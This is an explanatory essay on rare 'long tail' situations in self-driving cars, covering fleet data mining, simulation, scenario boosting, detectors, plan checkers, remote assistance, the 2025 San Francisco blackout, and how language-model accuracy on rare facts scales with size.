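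Group DRO fits driving data badly in one respect, because it needs groups defined in advance and nobody has a list of the groups that make up the tail of driving data. Sagawa and colleagues mostly used four or six groups, defined by people who already knew which clue was misleading.

### Searching a fleet's recordings

Bronstein and colleagues found a way to identify difficult driving scenes without specifying in advance what makes a scene difficult. Waymo routinely replays its recordings in simulation with new versions of its planning software in control. The researchers used 5,600 of these runs that had ended in a collision or near miss, and 80,000 that had not, to train a model to predict the outcome from the recorded scene. The model could then score millions of other recordings for difficulty, which takes much less computation than simulating them all.

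They used the scores to choose training data for a different planner. Training on a tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it. When they favoured difficult scenes in that tenth, the planner had 15% fewer collisions than one trained on everything, and kept to its route 14% better. They measured this on an ordinary mix of driving, so the planner didn't get better at difficult scenes by getting worse on average.

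*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find rare objects directly, since a difficult scene is not necessarily a rare one. The method estimates how densely the training data covers each region of a detection network's internal features, and treats objects in sparse regions as rare. It can pick out an oddly shaped vehicle even though its label is just "vehicle". Adding more such objects to the training data improved detection of rare objects by about 31% and also improved overall detection.

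By 2022, Mobileye could search 200 petabytes of recordings with queries in ordinary language and get thousands of results within seconds, according to its parent company, Intel.

Recordings matter so much because most come from cars driven by people. A camera in such a car can record a dangerous surprise while the driver deals with it, so no robotaxi has to meet it first. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports that more than 8 million vehicles upload data to the company each day. If each drove as far as the average American licence holder, they would cover about 110 billion miles a year. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, that is enough to meet about two-thirds of them. The uploads presumably contain only a small part of what the cameras capture, so the share of these kinds that reaches the company depends on how well each car's software selects the footage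 worth keeping.

### Simulated traffic that reacts

*SAFER* (2026) points out that a demonstration without mistakes also contains no corrections, so a model that only imitates doesn't learn how to recover from its own errors. Searching through more recordings of good driving doesn't solve this, but in a simulator, the model can make an error, observe the result and try something else.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two approaches at Waymo, using data from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their model imitated human drivers and also learned by trial and error in simulation, where it lost points for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. They trained versions on all the scenes, the hardest 10% or the hardest 1%, ranked by a difficulty model like Bronstein's. The table gives the percentage of ten-second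 test scenes in which the car hit something or left the road.

| Training scenes | Imitation only, hardest 1% of tests | Imitation only, all tests | With trial and error, hardest 1% of tests | With trial and error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.7% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Hardest 10% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Hardest 1% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

On the hardest tests, choosing harder training scenes cut the failure rate from 9.7% to 5.8%, and adding trial-and-error learning instead cut it to 3.7%. Doing both cut it to 2.6%. That was 38% lower than the rate for the best model that learned by imitation alone, a more advanced imitator that also practised in simulation.

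The other traffic in these simulations repeated its recorded movements whatever the car did. If the car braked earlier than the original driver had, the vehicle behind might drive straight through it. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined model, and 15 happened because a replayed road user ran into the car. Waymo now considers replayed traffic insufficient for this reason. It trains and tests its cars among simulated road users who respond when the car swerves or brakes. It also uses a separate AI model, the Waymo Critic, to look for bad driving on the road and in simulation, rather than relying on the driving model to evaluate itself.

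Waymo adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 into a driving simulator. The simulator is a world model, a network that generates what a car's sensors would detect next, given what the car does. According to Waymo's February announcement (Waymo, 2026), it produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe a scene in words, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have detected there. Waymo shows many striking scenes in the announcement but doesn't report whether training on them made its cars drive better.

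### Scenario boosting

Mobileye's method, scenario boosting, combines searching and simulation with an objective much like group DRO's. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start from boosting, an older technique that finds the examples a model gets wrong, gives them more weight and trains again. They describe its target as the largest loss on any single example:

max over examples (x, y) of ℓ(f_θ(x), y),

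where x is the input, y is the correct answer, f_θ is the model and ℓ is the loss. They replace it with the largest average loss on any scenario:

max over scenarios s of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s).

A scenario s is a situation that someone can describe in words, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic. G(s) is a source of real or generated variations on it.

Averaging within a scenario protects the method against bad data. Suppose there are 200 clips of fallen motorcyclists, and two have the wrong label. A model that correctly recognises the rider in every clip still has a loss of 1 on those two, so boosting single examples would keep training it on the wrong labels. Its average loss over the scenario is only 0.01, so scenario boosting would not give the scenario extra weight. A model that can't recognise fallen riders would have an average close to 1. The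 new objective can also include clips from outside the training set, because G(s) can supply them.

An AI agent called Meteor does the searching. It works on millions of hours of driving, which a vision-language model has already indexed with a written description of each clip and scores for properties such as visibility and rarity. If the driving model failed on a clip of a fallen motorcyclist, the process might go like this:

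1. Meteor proposes a cause, for example that the model relies on seeing a person upright.
2. It writes search queries that should turn up the same problem elsewhere, such as "person lying in lane" or "motorcycle on its side".
3. It retrieves the best matches and runs the current model on them. If the loss is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts that the failure is reproducible. Otherwise it treats the original failure as bad luck.
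4. If there are too few real clips, a simulator called Genario generates more, changing the light, the weather and the position of the rider.
5. The model trains on these clips, and the search begins again with whatever it now does worst.

In Mobileye's example, Meteor flagged that a model might be failing to detect partly hidden pedestrians, and searched for phrases such as "Torso visible, no legs".

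The big advantage over group DRO is that nobody has to list the groups in advance. A steady supply of new variations should also make it harder for the network to reach a low loss by memorising examples, a problem that Sagawa and colleagues had to use regularisation to solve.

However, the objective picks the scenario with the highest loss, regardless of how often it occurs or how much harm it does. Taken literally, it would prioritize a harmless mistake about a chicken costume over a small drop in reliability when a child runs into the road. Multiplying each scenario's loss by estimates of its frequency and harm would fix this, though both are hard to estimate for rare scenarios.

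Mobileye's May 2026 essays explain scenario boosting and show examples of what Meteor finds, but the company has published no measured gains from the method. The closest evidence comes from Waymo's studies, in which choosing harder scenes reduced collisions by 15% and adding trial and error reduced failures on the hardest tests by 38%. These are useful gains, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want to cut the loss 10,000-fold. If each round cut the loss by 38%, that would take about 19 rounds.

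### Are generated scenes hard in the right way?

A generated motorcyclist can look convincing to a person and still lack whatever caused the model's error in the real clip, such as glare on a visor or a weak lidar return from dark clothing. Fallen motorcyclists are rare in the generator's training data too. Waymo's world model learned about elephants from ordinary video, so the lidar data it generates for an elephant is an extrapolation. The behavior of other road users may be even harder to generate, because there is little data on how people act in the seconds before a crash. Liu and Feng warn that an inaccurate simulation can mislead developers by making a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

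One reply is to stay close to real footage. Waymo says its simulations are most realistic when they start from an actual video. Mobileye generates scenes only after Meteor has confirmed a real failure, so it can also check the generated copies against the real clip. If the model fails on the real clip but handles the copies, the copies probably lack what made the scene hard.

A better test would be to train a model on generated scenes of one kind and measure its errors on unseen real clips of that kind. Neither company's announcement includes such a result. Until one does, it seems safest to assume that generated scenes are good for finding a model's weaknesses but less certain to fix them.

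### The cost to ordinary driving

Training on rare cases can make a model worse at common ones. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. In Lu and colleagues' study, the model trained only by imitation failed in 6.9% of all tests when it trained on just the hardest 1% of scenes, compared with 4.4% when it trained on all of them. Having far fewer examples explains some of the difference, but the model had also trained on too little ordinary driving. Liu and Feng's theorem doesn't predict this, because it assumes that the model has nothing left to learn from ordinary examples.

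A safer car may also drive more hesitantly. The best combined model covered 88% of the distance that human drivers did, while the best imitation model covered 97%. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for making progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made the driving worse.

The same studies suggest that a moderate shift toward hard cases does little harm; the damage came from extreme shifts. Training on the hardest 10% of scenes worked better than training on all of them, on both ordinary and hard tests, and both Bronstein's and Jiang's methods improved overall performance.

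More failures in ordinary driving can be worth accepting in exchange for fewer in rare situations, depending on how harmful each kind of failure is. In the invented example of risk over 100 million miles, halving the failure rate in the thousand rare kinds of situation would prevent 500 units of harm, so failures in ordinary traffic would have to rise about sixfold to cancel the benefit. If every failure did the same harm, a rise of about 50% would cancel it.

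### Failures that nobody can name

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the long tail is "enumerable" with the right tools. They support this with a gallery of examples, including an aeroplane on a road and passengers spilling out of a bus, but these examples don't show that the number of rare cases is finite. Someone quoted in Tech Brew (2026) compares road junctions to Mad Libs, the game in which players fill in the blanks of a story, because so many strange things can turn up at one junction at once. Meteor could search for every pair of features, but not every combination.

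The list may not have to be complete if training on one scenario also teaches the model to handle similar ones. The methods of Bronstein and Jiang can also find difficult or unusual scenes that nobody has described, but only if the fleet has recorded them. Meteor can miss even recorded scenes because it relies on a vision-language model to describe each clip. If that model also mistakes a fallen rider for a bag of rubbish, a search for fallen riders will miss the clip.

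Naming a problem doesn't guarantee a solution either. In June, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Waymo had taken its robotaxis off freeways because they had been entering construction zones. This happened even though roadworks are one of the easiest unusual situations to describe, search for and simulate, and Waymo's simulation effort was the largest it had ever had.

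Mobileye deliberately excludes from Meteor what it calls "black swan" events, combinations of rare conditions so unlikely to recur that training on them would be pointless. It could estimate the combined probability of these events from its own records, as Good and Turing estimated the missing mass. If few of the failures investigated through Meteor are one of a kind, naming and retraining can remove most of the danger, but if most are, cars will keep failing in ways that no one has trained them to handle.

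## The case for building systems that stay safe when surprised

However well engineers search for rare cases, cars will meet some that nobody prepared them for. Koopman bases an approach to safety on this point in the 2026 essay on edge cases, arguing that the supply of rare cases is infinite for practical purposes because safe driving depends on local habits as well as on objects. For example, residents leave chairs in the street to reserve parking spaces, and students run from their bus across a busy road because class is about to start. The world also keeps changing, so a list that was complete today would soon be out of date. Koopman thinks that catching enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Until then, safety depends on what a car does in situations its training left out.

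Training makes failures less likely in the kinds of situation it covers. A car that slows down, stops or asks for help whenever it is unsure could make failures both less likely and less harmful in thousands of kinds of situation at once, including kinds nobody has thought of. A general fallback that coped with nine surprises out of ten would immediately cut the number of unhandled surprises tenfold. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, that cut takes about 230 billion miles of driving. Such a fallback is hard to build because every layer of protection that engineers have proposed can itself fail.

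### Limits on where the car may drive

The simplest protection is to keep a self-driving car out of situations where surprises are likely. Its operating domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and road types in which it may drive. Excluding snow from this domain, for example, removes every rare case that happens only in snow.

Older safety standards rely on a person to enforce such limits, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car has to enforce them itself. It should refuse to start a trip outside its domain, and it needs a safe response when conditions change mid-trip. This happened in Beijing in September 2025, when hail fell on robotaxis run by the Chinese company Pony.ai. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes how fallback systems brought the cars to the side of the road. A remote assistant then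 spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and phoning the passengers still inside.

A limit drawn on a map is easy to enforce because the car can track its position, but a limit such as "no active roadworks" works only if the car can detect roadworks, which may be what it does badly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11, 2026, after three of them drove into an active construction closure. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), this happened despite restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents in May. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo then temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. A freeway ban is enforceable, but it also rules out the ordinary freeway trips that the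 cars could have made safely, and city streets have roadworks as well.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Inside its domain, a car needs a way to detect when a scene is unlike its training data. Most detectors compute a score S(x) for each input x and treat the input as familiar if S(x) is at least a threshold λ. Engineers usually set λ so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The simplest score is the network's confidence in its most likely answer.

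That score is unreliable because networks are often very confident about strange input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, traced the problem to the design of common networks. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, so the whole network is linear plus a constant within each of many regions. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number t, it eventually stays in one region, where the network's scores for the possible answers are t·Vx + a, with V and a fixed. The gap between the top two scores almost always grows linearly with t.

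With two possible answers, a gap of d between the scores gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 2 gives 88% confidence, and a gap of 10 gives more than 99.99%. The network's confidence therefore rises as inputs move further from the training data, even though it has less evidence there. Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a real image can be from the training data, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that infinitely many inputs still produce high confidence.

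Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to give low confidence far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that it dominates the others far from the data. Neither method helps much when a surprising input is close to the training data. For example, a scene with a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole contains only familiar parts, so a detector may find nothing unfamiliar.

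Recent detectors use better scores. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method built on a model trained on images and text. It compares each image with the known classes and with a set of unrelated ones, and updates its representation of each class as new images arrive. On the ImageNet collection, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 12.8% of unfamiliar ones, compared with about 19% for the previous method tested.

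Those error rates would be hard to tolerate on the road. Suppose a car meets a million scenes, 100 of them unfamiliar. A detector with those error rates would catch about 87 of the unfamiliar scenes but raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 570 would be genuine. Engineers can move the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the detector misses more unfamiliar scenes.

Many unfamiliar scenes are also harmless, like the chicken costume on the pavement. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) therefore introduces a monitor that predicts when an object detector has missed a person, whether or not the scene is unusual. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and raises an alarm when the mismatch is large. On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall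 and 84.5% in the photographs that the monitor accepted, with the alarm set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. In the pictures of rain, snow and fog that it accepted, the detector found 71.4% of people. Across six unfamiliar types, which also included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average was 34.2%, barely above the 32.8% achieved with the best older method. Some of these types, such as tattoos, matter little for driving, but the monitor had learned which images cause trouble from ordinary photographs, and what it learned carried over poorly to the images where it was most needed.

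### A second program that checks the plan

A car can also have protection that doesn't depend on noticing anything strange. Waymo uses a separate AI-based system to check every path its main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and to block any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This helps in rare cases because the system can reject a path through a large solid object, such as an aeroplane, without recognising what the object is.

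A checker helps more when its errors are independent of the planner's. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path in one scene out of 1,000, and the checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through in one scene out of 100,000. Now suppose half of the dangerous paths come from a mistake that the checker shares, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. The checker approves all of those, and a dangerous path gets through in about one scene out of 2,000. When two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in 2023, the software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go, so a checker relying on the same prediction would not have predicted a collision either.

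Traffic laws are also an imperfect backstop, because some surprises require a driver to break them. A police officer may wave a car through a red light, or a car may have to use the oncoming lane to get around a flooded one. A checker that enforced the laws strictly would stop the car in both cases, but a looser one would let more bad plans through.

### When stopping is the danger

When any of these layers raises an alarm, the car needs something safe to do. It usually tries to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that if a truck signals for help and nobody answers, it will make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway.

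A car also needs to understand the scene to pull over safely. In one accident described by Koopman and Widen, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit the person, then stopped. The software then lost track of the pedestrian and moved the car to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, it stayed in its lane. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student had minor injuries.

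Staying stopped on a fast road has its own dangers. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. A stopped car can also cause problems in slow traffic. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that holiday gridlock in July 2026 kept some Waymo cars idling until their batteries ran out, and the cars then blocked traffic for hours.

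### Asking a person for help

Koopman regards remote assistants as the main answer to rare cases and says the industry has admitted, by relying on them, that training alone won't be enough. Waymo's agents answer questions and suggest paths, and the car decides whether to follow the advice. Tesla's agents can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares Waymo's arrangement to air traffic control, but Koopman argues that the agents are responsible for safety whatever their job is called.

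Waymo's low ratio of remote assistance agents to cars doesn't by itself show that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) takes it as proof that they do, and notes that Chinese regulators long required about one agent for every three cars. On that date, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour. Together, Waymo's cars drove about 24,000 miles each hour, so the agents could have helped about once every three miles.

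The true rate at which self-driving cars get remote help is not public. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for it, and all seven refused to give it, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). In its letter to Markey, Waymo said only that requests per mile have fallen considerably and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

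One of Koopman's four conditions for safe remote assistance is that the car knows when to ask for help. This is difficult because neural networks tend to be overconfident in the very cases where they need it.

The assistant also has to understand the scene, and a live camera view may not be enough. A person lying on the ground may have tripped, or the car may have hit them. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The assistant may need to replay the last minute of video to find out, while the scene is confusing and other drivers are waiting.

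Remote assistants also need enough time and authority to act. Koopman expects that understanding a complicated scene could take tens of seconds. At 30 mph a car travels more than 130 metres in ten seconds, so remote help is useful only if the car can first slow down or stop by itself. Waymo accepts this and says its agents are not there to help avoid collisions. Its median one-way transmission delays are 150 milliseconds for American agents and 250 for those in the Philippines. Markey's office worries about transmission delays, but these are small compared with the seconds a person needs to think. An assistant who understands the problem may still be unable to solve it if company policy forbids moving the car.

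Finally, human errors have to be rare, because the car often can't catch them. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. Markey's office was concerned that Waymo's agents in the Philippines might lack American driving licences, but this error came from an agent in the United States.

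The car's caution made the outcome worse in this case, because the car had already stopped and should have stayed there. Asking for help improves safety only when the person's answer is more reliable than what the car would have done on its own.

### The San Francisco power outage

Even if all four conditions hold for one car, they can fail when hundreds of cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage knocked out traffic lights and mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

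Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests came in faster than agents could answer them. Cars waiting in the road for replies added to the jams.

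A staff large enough to handle separate surprises can be far too small for one that affects every car at once. Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 700 cars each ask once every half hour, about 23 requests arrive each minute and the agents are mostly idle. Now suppose that every car needs an answer at every dark signal and the signals are a minute's drive apart. Together the cars can pass only 140 signals a minute, so each car takes five minutes per signal and spends four of them waiting.

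The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during a December power outage. Frances Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could stop several times, so the first figure is probably also a count of stops. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Some robotaxis also blocked one another, and a post on the site of Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that freeing them may mean moving particular cars first. That is hard for assistants who deal with each car separately.

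In January, Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The transportation authority counts at least three such cars. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

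Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had phoned the company that day to ask it to remove the cars, so the decision may not have been entirely Waymo's own. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, but called the episode an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

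Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and has set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. At a hearing in March 2026, it apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity for remote help. The changes should make another power cut easier to handle, but an earthquake could also close roads and cut off communications. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

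### Do fallbacks have a tail of their own?

Fallbacks are also built with finite data and testing, so rare cases can defeat them as well as the driving model. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor was much weaker on unfamiliar types of image, and Waymo's confirmation checks worked until there was an outage larger than earlier ones. One could therefore object that fallbacks only move the problem to another part of the system.

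A fallback has an easier job than a driver, because a few responses can cover many kinds of surprise. Its success rate is also easier to measure. Suppose a car encounters 1,000 surprises in a billion miles and its fallback handles 900 of them. Engineers would know the success rate to within about two percentage points, even if all 1,000 surprises were of different kinds and other kinds had yet to appear. This estimate applies only to surprises that the engineers notice and that occur on the same roads. It is also of little use for events that affect many cars at once, because a city-wide power cut is a single event however many cars it stops.

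The harm from excessive caution is harder to avoid. If only one alarm in 570 is genuine, stopping at every alarm makes sense only when stopping for a genuine one prevents more than about 570 times the harm that a needless stop causes. A gentle slowdown might pass that test, but a dead stop on a freeway probably would not. The best first response to an unclear scene is therefore often to slow down and gather more information.

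Koopman describes driving toward a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle. Something about the scene seemed odd, so Koopman slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see. A car driving between them would have caught the leash. People often get through situations they have never seen before by slowing down when something seems odd.

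Human drivers don't always respond safely to surprises either, and a fair comparison has to include their mistakes. In Austin, five human drivers passed the same school bus as a Waymo car, four while the Waymo was stopped and the fifth just after it drove on. Koopman and Widen describe mistakes that they accept people make too. A fallback can therefore be worth having even if it isn't perfect, though human hesitation doesn't normally stop hundreds of cars at once.

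Koopman goes too far in saying that the industry has admitted defeat. The use of assistants shows that cars need help now, but it doesn't show that they always will. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) makes the more measured prediction that people will stay involved for this decade and probably the next. If Waymo's requests for help per mile keep falling as it enters new cities, without a rise in cases where a car should have asked for help and didn't, that would be good evidence that training is shrinking the tail. Outsiders can't check this while the companies keep the figures private.

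## Do larger models close the gap on rare cases?

People who say that larger models are closing the gap on rare cases may mean that accuracy on rare cases rises with scale, that it is catching up with accuracy on common cases, or that the remaining errors are few enough for safety. Each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose a larger model raises accuracy from 20% to 40% on rare cases and from 50% to 90% on common ones. Accuracy has improved on both, but the gap has widened from 30 percentage points to 50, and a car that handled only 40% of rare situations would be dangerous.

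### Rare facts and model size

The clearest evidence comes from language models, because researchers can count how often a fact appears in the training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

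People who could read the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model without them. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the documents do seem to cause the difference in accuracy.

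On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of points to accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, though their introduction gives a figure a thousand times lower. Even the lower figure extrapolates to a model thousands of times larger than any they tested.

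The same results suggest that the gap widened as BLOOM grew. On the questions with the most documents, the largest version was more than four times as accurate as the smallest. The smallest therefore got fewer than a quarter of those questions right, so its gap must have been under 25 points, compared with 30 for the largest version.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found the same relationship with size in newer models. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Developers keep fitting the same reasoning skill into smaller models, but a model has to store a fact like the year a contest began, because it can't be worked out from other facts. When asked about a computer scientist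 with 10 to 50 citations, even the largest model could not reliably name the person's field and one real piece of their work.

Li also had trouble getting a language model to write hard questions. About 82% of its questions were in the two easiest tiers, no matter how obscure the request. Engineers who ask a model to invent rare driving scenes may face a similar limit.

Li describes accuracy on each tier as an S-shaped curve, with the curve for rarer facts shifted towards larger models. With curves like these, the gap can widen and then close as models grow. This happens, for example, if accuracy on common cases is 1/(1 + e^(−2(x−9))), where x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, and accuracy on rare cases follows the same formula with 11 in place of 9.

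| Parameters | Accuracy, common cases | Accuracy, rare cases | Gap in points | Error rate on rare cases ÷ error rate on common ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 11.9% | 0.2% | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 billion | 88.1% | 11.9% | 76.2 | 7.4 |
| 1 trillion | 99.8% | 88.1% | 11.7 | 48 |

As models grow from 10 billion parameters to a trillion, the accuracy gap between common and rare cases shrinks to less than a sixth of its size, but the models go from being 7 times as likely to fail on a rare case as on a common one to 48 times as likely. A model can therefore close most of its accuracy gap while its failures become more concentrated in the tail, which matters because safety depends on errors.

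### Stored facts that models can't recall

For the best models, size may no longer be the main limit on well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it.

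GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. The best models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall between the two was often more than 25%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

These results are consistent with Li's if the two tests differ in how rare their facts are. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, so even its obscure articles probably get more weight than the web pages of a little-cited researcher. Better recall may be enough for the Wikipedia facts, but models still seem to lack the capacity to store more obscure ones.

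*Beyond Questions* (2026) compares three models on 600 subjects, grouped by how many statements the public database Wikidata holds about each. Recall is the share of the reference facts that a model produced, and precision is the share of the model's statements that were correct.

| Model | Recall, least popular | Recall, most popular | Precision, least popular | Precision, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
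| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 38.7% | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 36.2% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 8.1% | 51.1% | 54.2% |

Llama 4 Scout had the smallest gap in recall between popular and obscure subjects because it recalled little about either. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, but its statements about obscure subjects were almost as reliable as those about popular ones. It mostly failed in the safer way, by leaving facts out rather than making more of them up.

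*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports that GPT-5's long answers scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual accuracy on popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. Smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about half as well on rare subjects as on popular ones, so GPT-5's gap was proportionally smaller, but it still made too many errors on rare subjects for anyone to rely on its answers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), likewise reports that scaling has raised average performance across the field but failures on rare knowledge persist.

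A language model can also look facts up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search, accuracy rose at every level of rarity, most of all on rare facts. But *With Argus Eyes* (2026) points out that search systems that match texts by meaning often miss documents about uncommon subjects, so adding search does not fully close the gap. Search also helps a self-driving car less, because the car has no time to look anything up when a scooter falls in front of it.

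### Why some false answers don't depend on model size

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a language model gives false answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training data contain N examples, each a question with its answer or with "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

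error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur.

If 20% of birthday examples are singletons, meaning they appear only once, and the model trains on N = 100 million examples with δ = 0, it gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With a million examples, the correction for sample size is much larger and the bound falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate of about the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly exact when there is plenty of data.

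The bound rests on the Good–Turing estimate: the share of facts that appear only once in the training data is roughly the chance that the next question is about a fact missing from the data. If the missing fact is a birthday, a guess is wrong 364 times in 365. The model could say "I don't know", but training text that mentions a birthday usually gives the date, so a model that matches the text's frequencies does too.

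The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so the same limit applies to a larger model trained on the same text. More text can lower the singleton rate, but only slowly if the tail is heavy. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of the theorem that left out questions and "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) adds further lower bounds.

The theorem applies only to calibrated models. Models are usually calibrated right after pretraining, but developers can then train them to admit ignorance, which makes them less calibrated in this sense but more honest. The theorem therefore doesn't make false answers inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher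 than one that abstains.

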